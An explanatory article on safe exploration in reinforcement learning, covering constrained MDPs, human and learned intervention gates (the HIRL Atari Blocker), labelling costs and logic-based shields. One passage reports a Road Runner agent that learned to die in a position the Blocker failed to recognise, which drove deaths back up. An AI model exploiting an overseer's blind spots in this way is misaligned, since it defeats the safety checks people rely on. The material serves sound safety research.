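# Safe exploration and intervention-gated learning in online reinforcement learning

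## Learning by trial and error under an overseer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow. Safe exploration is the problem of letting the agent learn this way without serious harm. One common approach is to add an overseer, which can be a person, a fixed rule or a learned monitor. The overseer watches the agent and can block or replace its actions. Each block or replacement is called an intervention.

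Suppose a small robot carries parcels down an office corridor that runs past the top of an open staircase. The floor is a grid of squares. At each step the robot is in some state (the square it stands on) and picks one of four actions: forward, back, left or right. It then receives a number called the reward, which is −1 for every step (to discourage delay), +50 for delivering a parcel and −1,000 for falling down the stairs. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. For a problem this small the policy could be a table, but usually it is a neural network. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

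A robot that only repeats the best route it has found will never find a better one, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results are still unknown. The simplest scheme takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one on, for example, 10% of steps. The robot also learns online, which means it updates its policy from its own actions as it takes them, not from a stored log of someone else's driving. It therefore has to be near the stairs to learn about them.

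Even after the robot has learned to rate the stairs as the worst place in the building, it can still fall down them by making a random move. Suppose its usual route passes eight squares with the drop on one side. On each square it has a 10% chance of making a random move, and one random move in four goes over the edge. Its chance of falling is then 2.5% per square, or about 18% per trip.

### The formal model

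Researchers write such a task as a Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the usual form:

M = (S, A, P, r, γ)

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking that action there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and its score is the expected return:

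J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E is the average over all the chance involved. With γ = 0.99, a fall a hundred steps ahead counts for a little over a third of a fall now. The agent's aim is the policy with the highest J. Nothing in the model marks a state as forbidden. The staircase is a square with a low number attached, and at the start the agent knows neither that number nor which moves lead there.

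### Why the harm comes before the lesson

An agent that explores at random has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that no agent can wholly avoid such states in a high-risk environment without some knowledge from outside its own experience. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, make the slightly more careful claim that, without prior knowledge, an agent with no model of its world will avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. For example, such a robot would have to fall down one staircase, after which it may well avoid others.

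An agent can avoid some real accidents by training in a simulator or by starting from recorded demonstrations by someone competent. An agent that builds a model of its world could in principle use safe experience to predict dangers it has not encountered, much as chemists avoid substances that nobody has ever been exposed to. But simulators model people poorly, and the benefit of demonstrations fades because, as García and Fernández observe, later exploration takes the agent into states that the demonstrations never covered.

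Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the guarantees of much classical exploration theory depend on ergodicity, the condition that the agent can get from any state to any other. Informally, this means that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", which is not true of a helicopter crash. They instead require that, if someone recalls the agent at a random moment, it can get home with at least a chosen probability δ. Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard, so they use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They also give a small example showing that actions cannot simply be sorted into safe and unsafe ones, since the same action in the same state can belong to a safe policy or an unsafe one, depending on how often the agent repeats it.

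A very large penalty cannot prevent the first catastrophe, because the agent receives it only when the catastrophe happens. It may also fail to prevent later ones. Saunders and colleagues tested this on the Atari game Pong, declaring one zone of the screen catastrophic and setting the penalty for entering it higher than anything the agent could earn in an episode. The agent learned to stay out most of the time but kept entering at a low rate that did not fall to zero. They traced this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once the agent stops visiting the zone, it receives no more penalties, so its estimates drift and it eventually goes back in. In some set-ups, a large enough penalty is not even available. The algorithm they used for Space Invaders clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so no single penalty could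 outweigh the score from the rest of the game.

The term "safe exploration" dates back at least to *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), in which Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues set out to "define and address" the problem with gas turbines in mind. Giving a turbine more fuel increases its power but also causes humming in the combustion chamber, which can damage it. They used a safety function to estimate how badly an action might turn out and a backup policy to return the system to known states, and tested both in simulation. By 2012 Moldovan and Abbeel noted a large number of articles on the subject, but the term had no agreed meaning. For instance, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) treated a state as risky when it was too far from any state the agent remembered, and *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision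 Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) still described an open problem with several competing definitions of safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave safe exploration its own section, alongside problems such as reward hacking, and called it arguably the most studied of them. Its example is a robot helicopter with a hard-coded override that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such an override works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

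### A limit on average harm, or no harm at all

"Safe" can mean two quite different things here. The more common formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost c(s, a) to the model and asks the agent to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_c(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs and d is the limit. Give the corridor robot a cost of 1 for a fall and 0 for everything else, leave discounting aside, and J_c is simply the chance of a fall per trip. A limit of d = 0.001 then allows one fall in a thousand trips. At 200 trips a day, that is a fall every five days from a robot that meets its safety requirement exactly.

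Algorithms often handle such a limit by putting a price on cost. The agent maximises r − λc, and the learning rule adjusts the price λ as it goes:

λ ← λ + α (J_c(π) − d)

Here α sets the size of each adjustment to λ, which increases while the agent is over the limit and decreases while it is under. A hand-picked penalty is the same method with λ fixed by guesswork. But an adjustable λ can rise only after the agent has exceeded the limit. The limit describes the policy that training should end with, and does little to restrict how many falls it takes to get there.

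The other requirement is that no failure ever happens, even on the first day of training. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. They note that such hard constraints are difficult to learn and that engineers often enforce them from outside. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) had datacentre cooling units and robots in mind, and added a layer that corrects the agent's action before the machine carries it out. Saunders and colleagues let the human overseer decide what counts as a catastrophe, based on whether the action would be unacceptable under any circumstances. For a car that is still learning, hitting a pedestrian would be a catastrophe by this test, but driving slowly would be acceptable.

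A price can hold down an average. To rule out even one failure, something has to stand between the agent's choice and the world.

### Three choices that make a gate

That something is a gate, a test at every step of whether the agent's own action goes through. In state s the agent proposes action a. The overseer arrives at some estimate ρ(s, a) of the risk, or of the agent's uncertainty, or of how far the agent and the overseer disagree, and compares it with an intervention threshold τ:

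executed action = a if ρ(s, a) < τ, otherwise a*

where a* is the fallback action. When the overseer is a person, ρ and τ are in the person's head, but the structure is the same. Three choices then fix the design: what triggers the intervention, what happens instead, and what the learner is told. The review of earlier robot systems in *UniIntervene++* (2026), itself a system for training robots in the real world, separates the field along similar lines.

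Interventions are traditionally divided into human-gated, where a teacher steps in, and agent-gated, where the learner asks for help. Knowing when to ask is difficult. Under one early rule that García and Fernández describe, the agent asked for help whenever its estimated values for all the available actions were nearly equal, which was taken as a sign that it was unsure. This rule is unreliable in a maze, where the true values are nearly equal too because a wrong turn adds only a few steps. Interventions can also be triggered automatically, with nobody present. A shield computes when to intervene from a model of the environment and a written safety rule, while a safety filter, used in continuous control, changes an action only when it would lead out of a set of safe states.

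The fallback action may be a fixed manoeuvre like the helicopter's climb, a backup controller, or whatever the human operator does. The overseer can also reject the agent's action and make it choose again. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that it can be hard to find a safe action while the agent waits for a human answer. A parcel robot can stand still while it waits, but a helicopter in the air has to keep flying.

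What the learner is told about an intervention deserves more attention than it gets. Suppose the robot proposes a step toward the stairs, the gate moves it forward instead, and the learning rule credits the result to the proposed step. The robot then has misleading evidence that stepping toward the stairs is a good way to get down the corridor. Crediting the action actually carried out removes this error, but the robot then needs a further signal to learn anything about the stairs. Saunders and colleagues replace the reward with a penalty whenever the human blocks an action. Other systems store the correction as a demonstration to copy. *UniIntervene++* describes another system, RLIF, as treating the start of a takeover as a negative reward, without assuming that the person's correction was good.

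A gate also changes the problem the agent is solving. Saunders and colleagues remark that frequent blocking in effect alters the game's transition function. When the gate blocks a, the next state follows P(s′ | s, a*) instead of P(s′ | s, a). The agent therefore learns the dynamics of the gated environment, and changing τ during training changes those dynamics.

### Training violations and unaided performance

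Evaluating gated learning requires two scores. Training violations are breaches of the safety requirement while the agent is still learning. Unaided performance is how well and how safely the trained agent behaves with the overseer switched off. In their survey, García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning to cover safety during "learning and/or deployment", so a method can meet the definition while doing well on only one of the two.

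An agent's training violations can be a poor guide to how safely it behaves without the gate, because a good gate withholds the experience that an unprotected agent would have learned from. A perfect gate keeps training violations at zero whatever the policy is like, so a perfect record is no evidence about the policy. The Pong experiments show a mild version of this. With blocking on, the agent mastered the game without a catastrophe, but it still attempted about one per hundred episodes, and each of those would have happened with the gate off. An agent can also have a bad record in training and behave well afterwards, if its accidents happened early and it remembers them. The intervention rate, which is the share of steps on which the overseer is in control, is not conclusive either, because it falls both when the agent learns and when somebody raises the threshold for intervening.

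An example shows how the two scores are related. Suppose an agent tries a dangerous action 1,000 times in training and the gate lets through an average of 1 in 500. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 1/500 = 2. If the gate's misses are independent, the chance of no failures is (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%, so the agent would probably still break a zero-failure rule even though the gate stops 99.8% of dangerous actions.

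One way to do better is to improve the gate. A 95% chance of no failures over the same 1,000 attempts requires a miss rate of about 1 in 19,500. Confirming that rate at 95% confidence would require testing the gate on about 58,000 dangerous examples without a miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses, but it also blocks more harmless actions, including some the agent needs to learn the task. The other way is to have the agent stop attempting dangerous actions. If it stops after 25 attempts, the original 1-in-500 gate already gives a 95% chance of no failures. This also helps once the gate is removed, because an agent that still makes 1,000 attempts will then have 1,000 failures instead of the two that the gate let through.

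The independence assumption is optimistic, because a learned gate tends to fail in particular kinds of situations rather than at random. An agent that earns reward in one of those situations will return to it, so the true count can be far above two.

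## A person blocking dangerous moves in Atari games

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested whether a person could block a learning agent's dangerous moves for a few hours and then hand the job over to a classifier. They called the method human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL) and tried it on three Atari games. An agent's deaths in Atari training do no real harm, so they had to choose which outcomes to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the normal game. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the barriers that protect the player, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level.

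### Handing over from the person to the Blocker

Each experiment began with an untrained agent and a slowed-down game. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of its reward. The software recorded each situation, the proposed action, and whether the person had blocked it.

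The researchers then paused the game and trained a second neural network, called the Blocker, to predict these labels from the screen image and the proposed action. Once it did well on examples held back from its training, it permanently replaced the person watching. The agent then kept learning for another 12 to 24 hours with the game running at normal speed, and received a penalty for every action the Blocker stopped.

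To keep things simple, the researchers used a separate rule for each game to replace a blocked action, though ideally the Blocker would also have learned replacements from the person. In Pong, the paddle moved up. In Space Invaders, the agent made the same move without shooting. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again, and the Blocker never rejected the action it scored as least dangerous, so the agent always had an action available. If every available move was fatal, one would still go through.

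The Blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. Standard classifier training does not penalize a missed catastrophe much more than a needless block, so the researchers used the threshold to make misses rare. They set it very low at first, which made the Blocker stop many harmless actions, and then raised it gradually until the agent had enough freedom to learn the game. Suppose the Blocker scores a harmless paddle movement at 0.1 and a catastrophic one at 0.6. A threshold of 0.05 blocks both, a threshold of 0.3 blocks only the catastrophic one, and a threshold of 0.7 blocks neither.

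This was good enough for Atari, but a threshold chosen this way comes with no estimate of how many dangerous actions will get through. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers a more principled method. A person watches a handful of robot runs and ends any that become unsafe. Conformal prediction, a statistical calibration technique, then sets the alarm's threshold so that it catches the fraction of future errors the user chose. Such guarantees assume that future runs resemble the ones the person watched, which is hard to ensure while the agent is still learning.

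### Two clean records and one exploit

Without an overseer, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that the frequent blocking made the games harder to learn. The blocked agents improved faster and reached much better scores than agents that were penalized but not blocked.

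The Pong Blocker also worked on agents other than the one it had learned from. One of these had trained on a version of the game that rewarded it for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker stopped all of its attempts too. However, this was a very easy test, because the zone is always in the same place and a very small network was enough to recognise it.

In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. At the lower rate, 16 million frames would still include about 1,600 deaths.

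An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had done much worse. Researchers already knew that agents in this game learn to die at the right moment so that they can repeat part of Level 1. An agent can score more there than on Level 2 until it has mastered Level 2, which takes a long time. The early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare in the first part of training. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. This position looks different from the others in the game, and the Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no overseer.

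The agent could learn to do this without any information about the Blocker. A blocked action brought a penalty, while a fatal action that the Blocker missed brought the game's usual reward, so ordinary learning favoured the missed actions whenever they raised the score. The death rate had spiked a few times earlier in training, but the agent's score had dropped each time, so learning did not favour repeating those deaths.

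To repair the Blocker, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in its 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. It is unclear whether a more careful labeller would have prevented the problem. By the time the exploit appeared, the agent had played about 800 frames for every frame in the training data, and careful labelling of early frames cannot cover a situation that appears only in later ones.

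### Why the agent forgets what is dangerous

After mastering the game, the Pong agent still attempted roughly one catastrophe per hundred episodes. There are two obvious explanations. The agent's algorithm, A3C, draws each action at random according to the policy's probabilities, so the agent may occasionally have drawn an unlikely action. Or continued training may have been changing the policy, so that catastrophic actions became likely again. To test these explanations, Saunders and colleagues made the agent always take its most probable action, set the learning rate (which controls the size of each update) to zero so that the policy stopped changing, or did both.

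| How the agent chose its action | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable action | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | 0 | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness from the agent's choice of actions while it was still learning made attempts at catastrophic actions more than six times as common. Stopping the learning but keeping the randomness cut attempts to a quarter of the original rate, and removing the randomness as well eliminated them. So continued learning explains most of the original rate, and unlucky draws explain a small part. It is less clear why the agent that learned without randomness did so much worse. Once an update has made a catastrophic action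 the most probable one, this agent may take it every time the situation comes up, whereas an agent that draws at random sometimes does something else.

Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability that its policy assigned to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. This suggests that freezing a policy makes it safe only if the probability is low at that moment, and the game score is little help in telling when it is.

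Without the Blocker, the agent would have to cause a real catastrophe each time it relearned the danger, which is why HIRL never retires the Blocker. (Other researchers have since trained agents under different kinds of protection and then taken the protection away.)

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) had already described the same kind of forgetting in deep Q-networks, agents that learn a value for each action and train on a store of past experience. The store has limited room, so old accidents and their penalties eventually drop out. The paper proposes a separate "fear model", which predicts whether a catastrophe is likely within a set number of steps and lowers the agent's value estimates accordingly. The fear model keeps its own collection of dangerous states and never discards them, which is practical as long as catastrophes are infrequent.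 A3C has no store of past experience, so it is probably at least as vulnerable to forgetting.

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) may help explain how an agent can keep playing perfect Pong while its behaviour near the forbidden zone changes so much. In typical Atari agents, a single update changed the preferred action in roughly 10% of states. More than 50 practitioners guessed how many updates a change of that size would take, and their median answer was 1,000. Late in training, the figure was still about 5% per update, even in Pong, where the agent was arguably playing optimally. Most of these changes do not affect the score, so an agent's results can look stable while its response to a rarely visited danger keeps changing. The agents in the study learned action values, so the figures may not carry over to A3C.

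Forgetting remains a problem for newer methods. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compared algorithms on sequences of changing tasks and found that those designed for safety did less harm than ordinary ones but forgot more of what they had learned. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained an agent to safely cross Frozen Lake, a small grid world with holes in the ice. They then moved the holes, retrained the agent, and tested it on the original layout. After ordinary retraining, only 10% of its runs were safe. A standard remedy, which penalises changes to the network weights that mattered most for the old task, raised this to 60%.

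SafeAdapt itself kept every run safe and learned the new layout just as well. It computes a range for each weight within which the policy provably never prefers an unsafe action in the old layout, then clips every update to keep the weights within those ranges. Computing the ranges requires checking every state in which some action is unsafe, which is feasible for a four-by-four grid but hardly for Atari screens. Anisimov and colleagues also warn that an overseer that overrides unsafe actions may hide forgetting without preventing it, as the Blocker did in Pong.

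### What the watching costs

Four and a half hours of one person's time does not sound like much. To see how the cost would grow, Saunders and colleagues began with the obvious formula

C = t × N

where C is the total time the person spends, t is the average time to judge one observation, and N is the number of observations. What the Blocker really needs, though, is enough examples of catastrophes, and most observations are harmless. If the person sees k observations for each catastrophic one, and the Blocker needs N_cat catastrophic examples, then N = k × N_cat and

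C = t × k × N_cat

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker learned from 120 catastrophic examples. The person therefore spent 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The value of k can become very large. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen most of the time, and k had risen to around 100,000. If the person had started with an agent that was already this careful, perhaps because it had trained on a similar game, collecting the same 120 examples to train the classifier would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days without a break, or 333 working days in eight-hour shifts.

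So the more careful the agent is, the more human labor it takes to train its Blocker. Even a careful agent may need one, because behaving well in a similar environment does not guarantee that it will behave well in the new one.

A version of this problem came up in Space Invaders. The agent normally starts on the left of the screen. Once the person had blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier, where it would receive no penalty, and for many episodes it never went near the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples for all three barriers would take 70 hours. To avoid this, they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right, then returned to the normal starting position once the Blocker took over.

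Other games have no such easy fix. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with many rooms, walking off a ledge might count as a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues thought agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, which would take a person at least a year to watch.

The formula also suggests ways to reduce the time the person spends. A person needs at least 0.1 seconds per judgement, which limits how far t can fall. A Blocker that learns from fewer examples would reduce N_cat, and an agent that sought out catastrophes early, while the person was still there to stop it, would reduce k. The person could also take breaks while the agent is far from danger, but then something has to decide when to call them back, without missing any new kind of catastrophe. Agents that decide when to ask for help have since become a separate research topic.

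### What made the Atari tests easy

Two of the paper's authors were the overseers. They knew exactly what the Blocker had to learn, but still made enough mistakes in the Road Runner labels to matter. A hired overseer with less interest in the outcome might well make more.

They also chose only catastrophes that a person can avert at the last moment. In Pong, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can still move up. Losing a point, however, often results from an error hundreds of frames earlier that the person can't correct just before the ball goes past. To prevent that sort of failure, both the person and the Blocker need some skill at the game. Many road accidents also have to be prevented early. For example, a car on ice needs to brake long before it reaches an obstacle.

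The games were also convenient because every catastrophe could happen right at the start, so the person did not have to wait for the agent to reach a later level. And the researchers could slow the game down to give the person time to react, which is not possible with a moving vehicle.

### Later attempts to reduce the labour

In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) addressed the last-moment problem by giving the overseer a learned model of the environment. Before each action, the system simulates several steps of the agent's current policy and runs a Blocker on the predicted states. If the danger score of any predicted state exceeds a threshold, a planning algorithm picks a safer action instead. They tested this on a puck that has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. A version of HIRL with the same Blocker also worked when the puck could stop instantly, but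 it failed when the puck needed several steps to brake, while the look-ahead system had almost no catastrophes.

Looking ahead also made labelling easier, because the person only had to mark contact with the obstacle, which took about 0.1 seconds per judgement. The system then used the model to work out which earlier states led to contact. To keep k low, Xu and colleagues sometimes started the agent near the obstacle and withheld the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent would not learn to avoid it too soon. Labelling took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a simulated four-legged robot. Letting an agent hit things on purpose is an option only when the obstacle is simulated or soft, or when the person can label the move before it happens.

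Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, made each label more useful by training the Blocker on the behaviour of an agent that plans with a learned model. In a small grid world where the catastrophe was stepping into water, a Blocker trained this way on 1,000 labelled steps classified 89% of test cases correctly and missed no dangerous actions. A Blocker trained on a conventional agent classified 78% correctly and missed 4% of the dangerous actions. During training, the planning-based system with its Blocker entered the water 22 times, compared with 157 for a conventional agent with a Blocker. This is a large improvement, but the 22 entries suggest that the test cases, in which the Blocker missed no dangerous actions, did not cover everything the agent went on to do.

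A more radical way to save labour is to stop watching live training. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, had people explore a simulated arena with a drop at its edges, then used the recordings to train a model that generates video of what would happen next. Other people rated generated clips, including clips of falls, by drawing a curve of how well things were going at each moment. Their ratings trained a second model, and the agent used both models to plan its actions. The process took 160 person-hours of exploring and 10 of rating, far more than the Pong experiment. But the raters did not have to wait for a careful agent to make a mistake, because the system could generate dangerous clips on demand.

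The method resulted in between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than a conventional agent, which fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. With the method, all the falls during training were mistakes by the people exploring. But its agent collected on average only two of the three apples in the arena, while the conventional agent collected all three.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) consider constant human oversight infeasible, and in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* they reduce live oversight further. In their system, a user plays a car-racing game for a few minutes inside a learned simulator and deliberately drives badly some of the time. The user then compares pairs of clips and labels each clip as safe or unsafe, and the system gives preferences based on safety more weight in training. Experiments with real users showed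 that generating clips this way needed much less computation than other methods, and that the safety labels could make the deployed agent safer. However, building the simulator requires recordings of real driving that include some failures, so someone must already have had accidents or staged milder versions of them.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) saves effort by collecting judgements on longer stretches of behaviour, though some of its test environments still required judgements of individual states. The feedback came from the environment's true cost function, which is more consistent than a person would be.

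Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, replaced the person with CLIP, a general-purpose model that measures how well an image matches a written description, and used it to supply safety feedback to simulated cars. The feedback adjusted the agent's training but did not block any actions. In the hardest driving setting, the share of episodes with catastrophic costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, apparently partly because some of the cars hardly drove. In the easiest setting, the share rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. In a separate racing task, they found no warning in CLIP's scores during the 40 steps before a collision, so a Blocker that relied on those scores would have had no signal to intervene before the crash.

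## Shields computed from a written safety rule

A learned gate like the Road Runner Blocker can fail in situations unlike its training data. Sometimes designers can write down what must never happen and describe roughly how the world responds to the agent's actions. A shield uses this knowledge to rule out dangerous actions in advance. Computer scientists first proposed shields for ordinary control systems, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to agents that are still learning.

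### From a rule to a set of allowed actions

The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to keep energy use low. Nobody knows exactly how energy use depends on the water level, so the agent has to learn this. The designers know only that at most 1 litre per second flows out and that between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

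Designers write such a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. In this notation, G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". Most of the tank's rule looks like this:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The first two parts of the rule keep the water level between its limits. The third requires the valve to stay closed for two more steps after it closes, and a matching part requires it to stay open for two more steps after it opens. Shields mostly handle rules like these, where any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. A requirement that a drone eventually reach its destination is different, because no finite delay proves that the drone will never arrive.

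The computer then treats the task as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move that the model permits. It starts with the set of states that break the rule, then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set, until none are left to add. In each remaining state, the agent has at least one action that keeps it outside the set however the environment responds. The shield allows all such actions and blocks the rest. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

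The tank's shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it at 93 adds at most 2 litres a second for three seconds, which brings the level to no more than 99, but opening it at 94 could bring it to 100. A gate that reacted only at 99 litres would therefore act too late. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since closing it at 3 could leave the tank empty three seconds later.

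Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rule holds during and after training, and that the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a breach in some environment that fits the model. Both results depend on the model being right. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the room.

### Allowing a small risk

A shield that allows only actions guaranteed to be safe may leave an agent with no action at all when some risk is unavoidable. For example, a delivery drone may be unable to rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically. Probabilistic shields instead calculate how likely each action is to lead to a breach, and block actions whose probability exceeds an intervention threshold. They often calculate this risk over only a fixed number of steps, because even a tiny risk at each step makes a breach nearly certain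 over an unlimited time.

The risk of taking action a in state s, looking h steps ahead, is

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and m(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of a breach that any policy could achieve from s′ over the remaining h − 1 steps. This probability is 1 if s′ already breaks the rule, and 0 for any other state when no steps remain. The computer starts from these values and works up to longer horizons, setting each m(s, h) to the risk of the safest action in s.

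Suppose the corridor robot from the first section comes to a wet patch of floor near the stairs. If it slides to the very edge, it falls 20% of the time even if it then does the safest thing. Stepping back has a 1% chance of making it slide to the edge, going forward has a 4% chance, and cutting the corner has a 25% chance. If there are no other dangers, the risks are:

- stepping back: 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002
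- going forward: 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008
- cutting the corner: 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05

A threshold of 0.01 allows the robot to step back or go forward. A threshold of 0.001 allows no action, but the robot has to do something, so the shield needs a fallback rule. A common rule allows only the least risky action. The robot then steps back, at twice the risk set by the threshold, and may never get past the stairs.

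*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a more permissive fallback rule, which allows any action whose risk is within 0.01 of the lowest. Under that rule the robot could go forward after all, and making the threshold ten times stricter would have changed nothing on this square. A shield's strictness therefore depends on its fallback rule as well as its threshold.

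The shield does not limit the total risk either, because the calculation starts afresh whenever a risky step turns out well. If the robot goes forward on 100 wet squares per trip, each with a 0.8% chance of a fall, it falls on about 55% of its trips without the shield ever intervening. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this drawback.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can, in every case, both keep total risk within a limit and avoid interfering with policies that already meet it. Suppose the limit is 0.5, and a robot's first move takes it left or right with equal probability. On each side it can then choose a safe action or a fatal one. A policy that picks the fatal action on only one side has a total risk of 0.5, which is within the limit, but a policy that picks it on both sides always fails. If the robot is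 on the left and proposes the fatal action, whether the shield should block it depends on what the robot would have done on the other side. Blocking it may interfere with a policy that is within the limit, but if the shield allows the fatal action on both sides, the total risk can reach 1.

Heck and colleagues offer two compromises. An optimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the paths it did not take. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it can let the total exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those paths. It enforces the limit, but in their experiments it allowed only the actions that a shield with no tolerance for risk would allow.

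*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having the agent choose, with each action, how to divide its remaining risk among the possible next states. In the example, the agent could accept certain failure on the left and none on the right, which averages 0.5, but not certain failure on both sides. The shield can then enforce the limit on total risk and, under mild assumptions, still let the agent do nearly as well as any safe policy could.

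### Blocking before or after the choice

A shield can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or it can replace the agent's chosen action if that action is unsafe.

When the shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, the agent picks the remaining action it currently rates highest. The agent always carries out the action it chose, so it is clear which action earned the reward. But the learning algorithm has to accept a list of allowed actions that changes from step to step. Several popular algorithms have versions that do, and adapting one that does not can be difficult.

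Overwriting works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. The fallback action could be braking, the least risky action, or the allowed action that the agent values most. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of up to three actions. The shield carries out the first safe one, and substitutes another action only if all of them are unsafe.

If the shield hides blocked actions from the agent, the agent gets no evidence about them, which matters if somebody later removes the shield. The agent can get some evidence if it proposes actions and the shield overwrites the blocked ones, but what it learns depends on how the algorithm assigns credit.

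### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the corridor robot has two actions on a square beside the stairs. Moving sideways would take it over the edge, and moving forward completes a delivery worth +10. The robot starts with an estimated value of 0 for each action. Every update moves an estimate halfway towards the reward received, ignoring later rewards for simplicity. The robot proposes moving sideways, the shield moves it forward instead, and the robot receives the +10.

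| What the algorithm updates | Value of sideways | Value of forward | Next proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The proposed action only | 5 | 0 | Sideways |
| The executed action only | 0 | 5 | Forward |
| Both, with the same reward | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Both, with a penalty of −10 for the proposed action | −5 | 5 | Forward |

Crediting only the proposed action produces the misleading evidence described in the first section. This does no harm while the shield is on, but the robot will keep proposing to walk off the edge.

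Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the executed action, which leaves the estimate for moving sideways at 0. This works here because moving forward earns a reward. On an ordinary square, where the robot loses 1 point per step, the estimate for moving forward drops below 0. Moving sideways then has the higher estimate, so the robot proposes it every time it reaches that square.

Penalizing the proposed action, as in the Atari experiments, solves this, but it can leave the agent with a worse policy. Alshiekh and colleagues tested updating both the executed and the proposed action, with and without a penalty for the proposed one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the only shielded agent that found the best route ranked three actions and received no penalties. Shielded agents that received penalties or proposed only one action at a time settled on a worse route.

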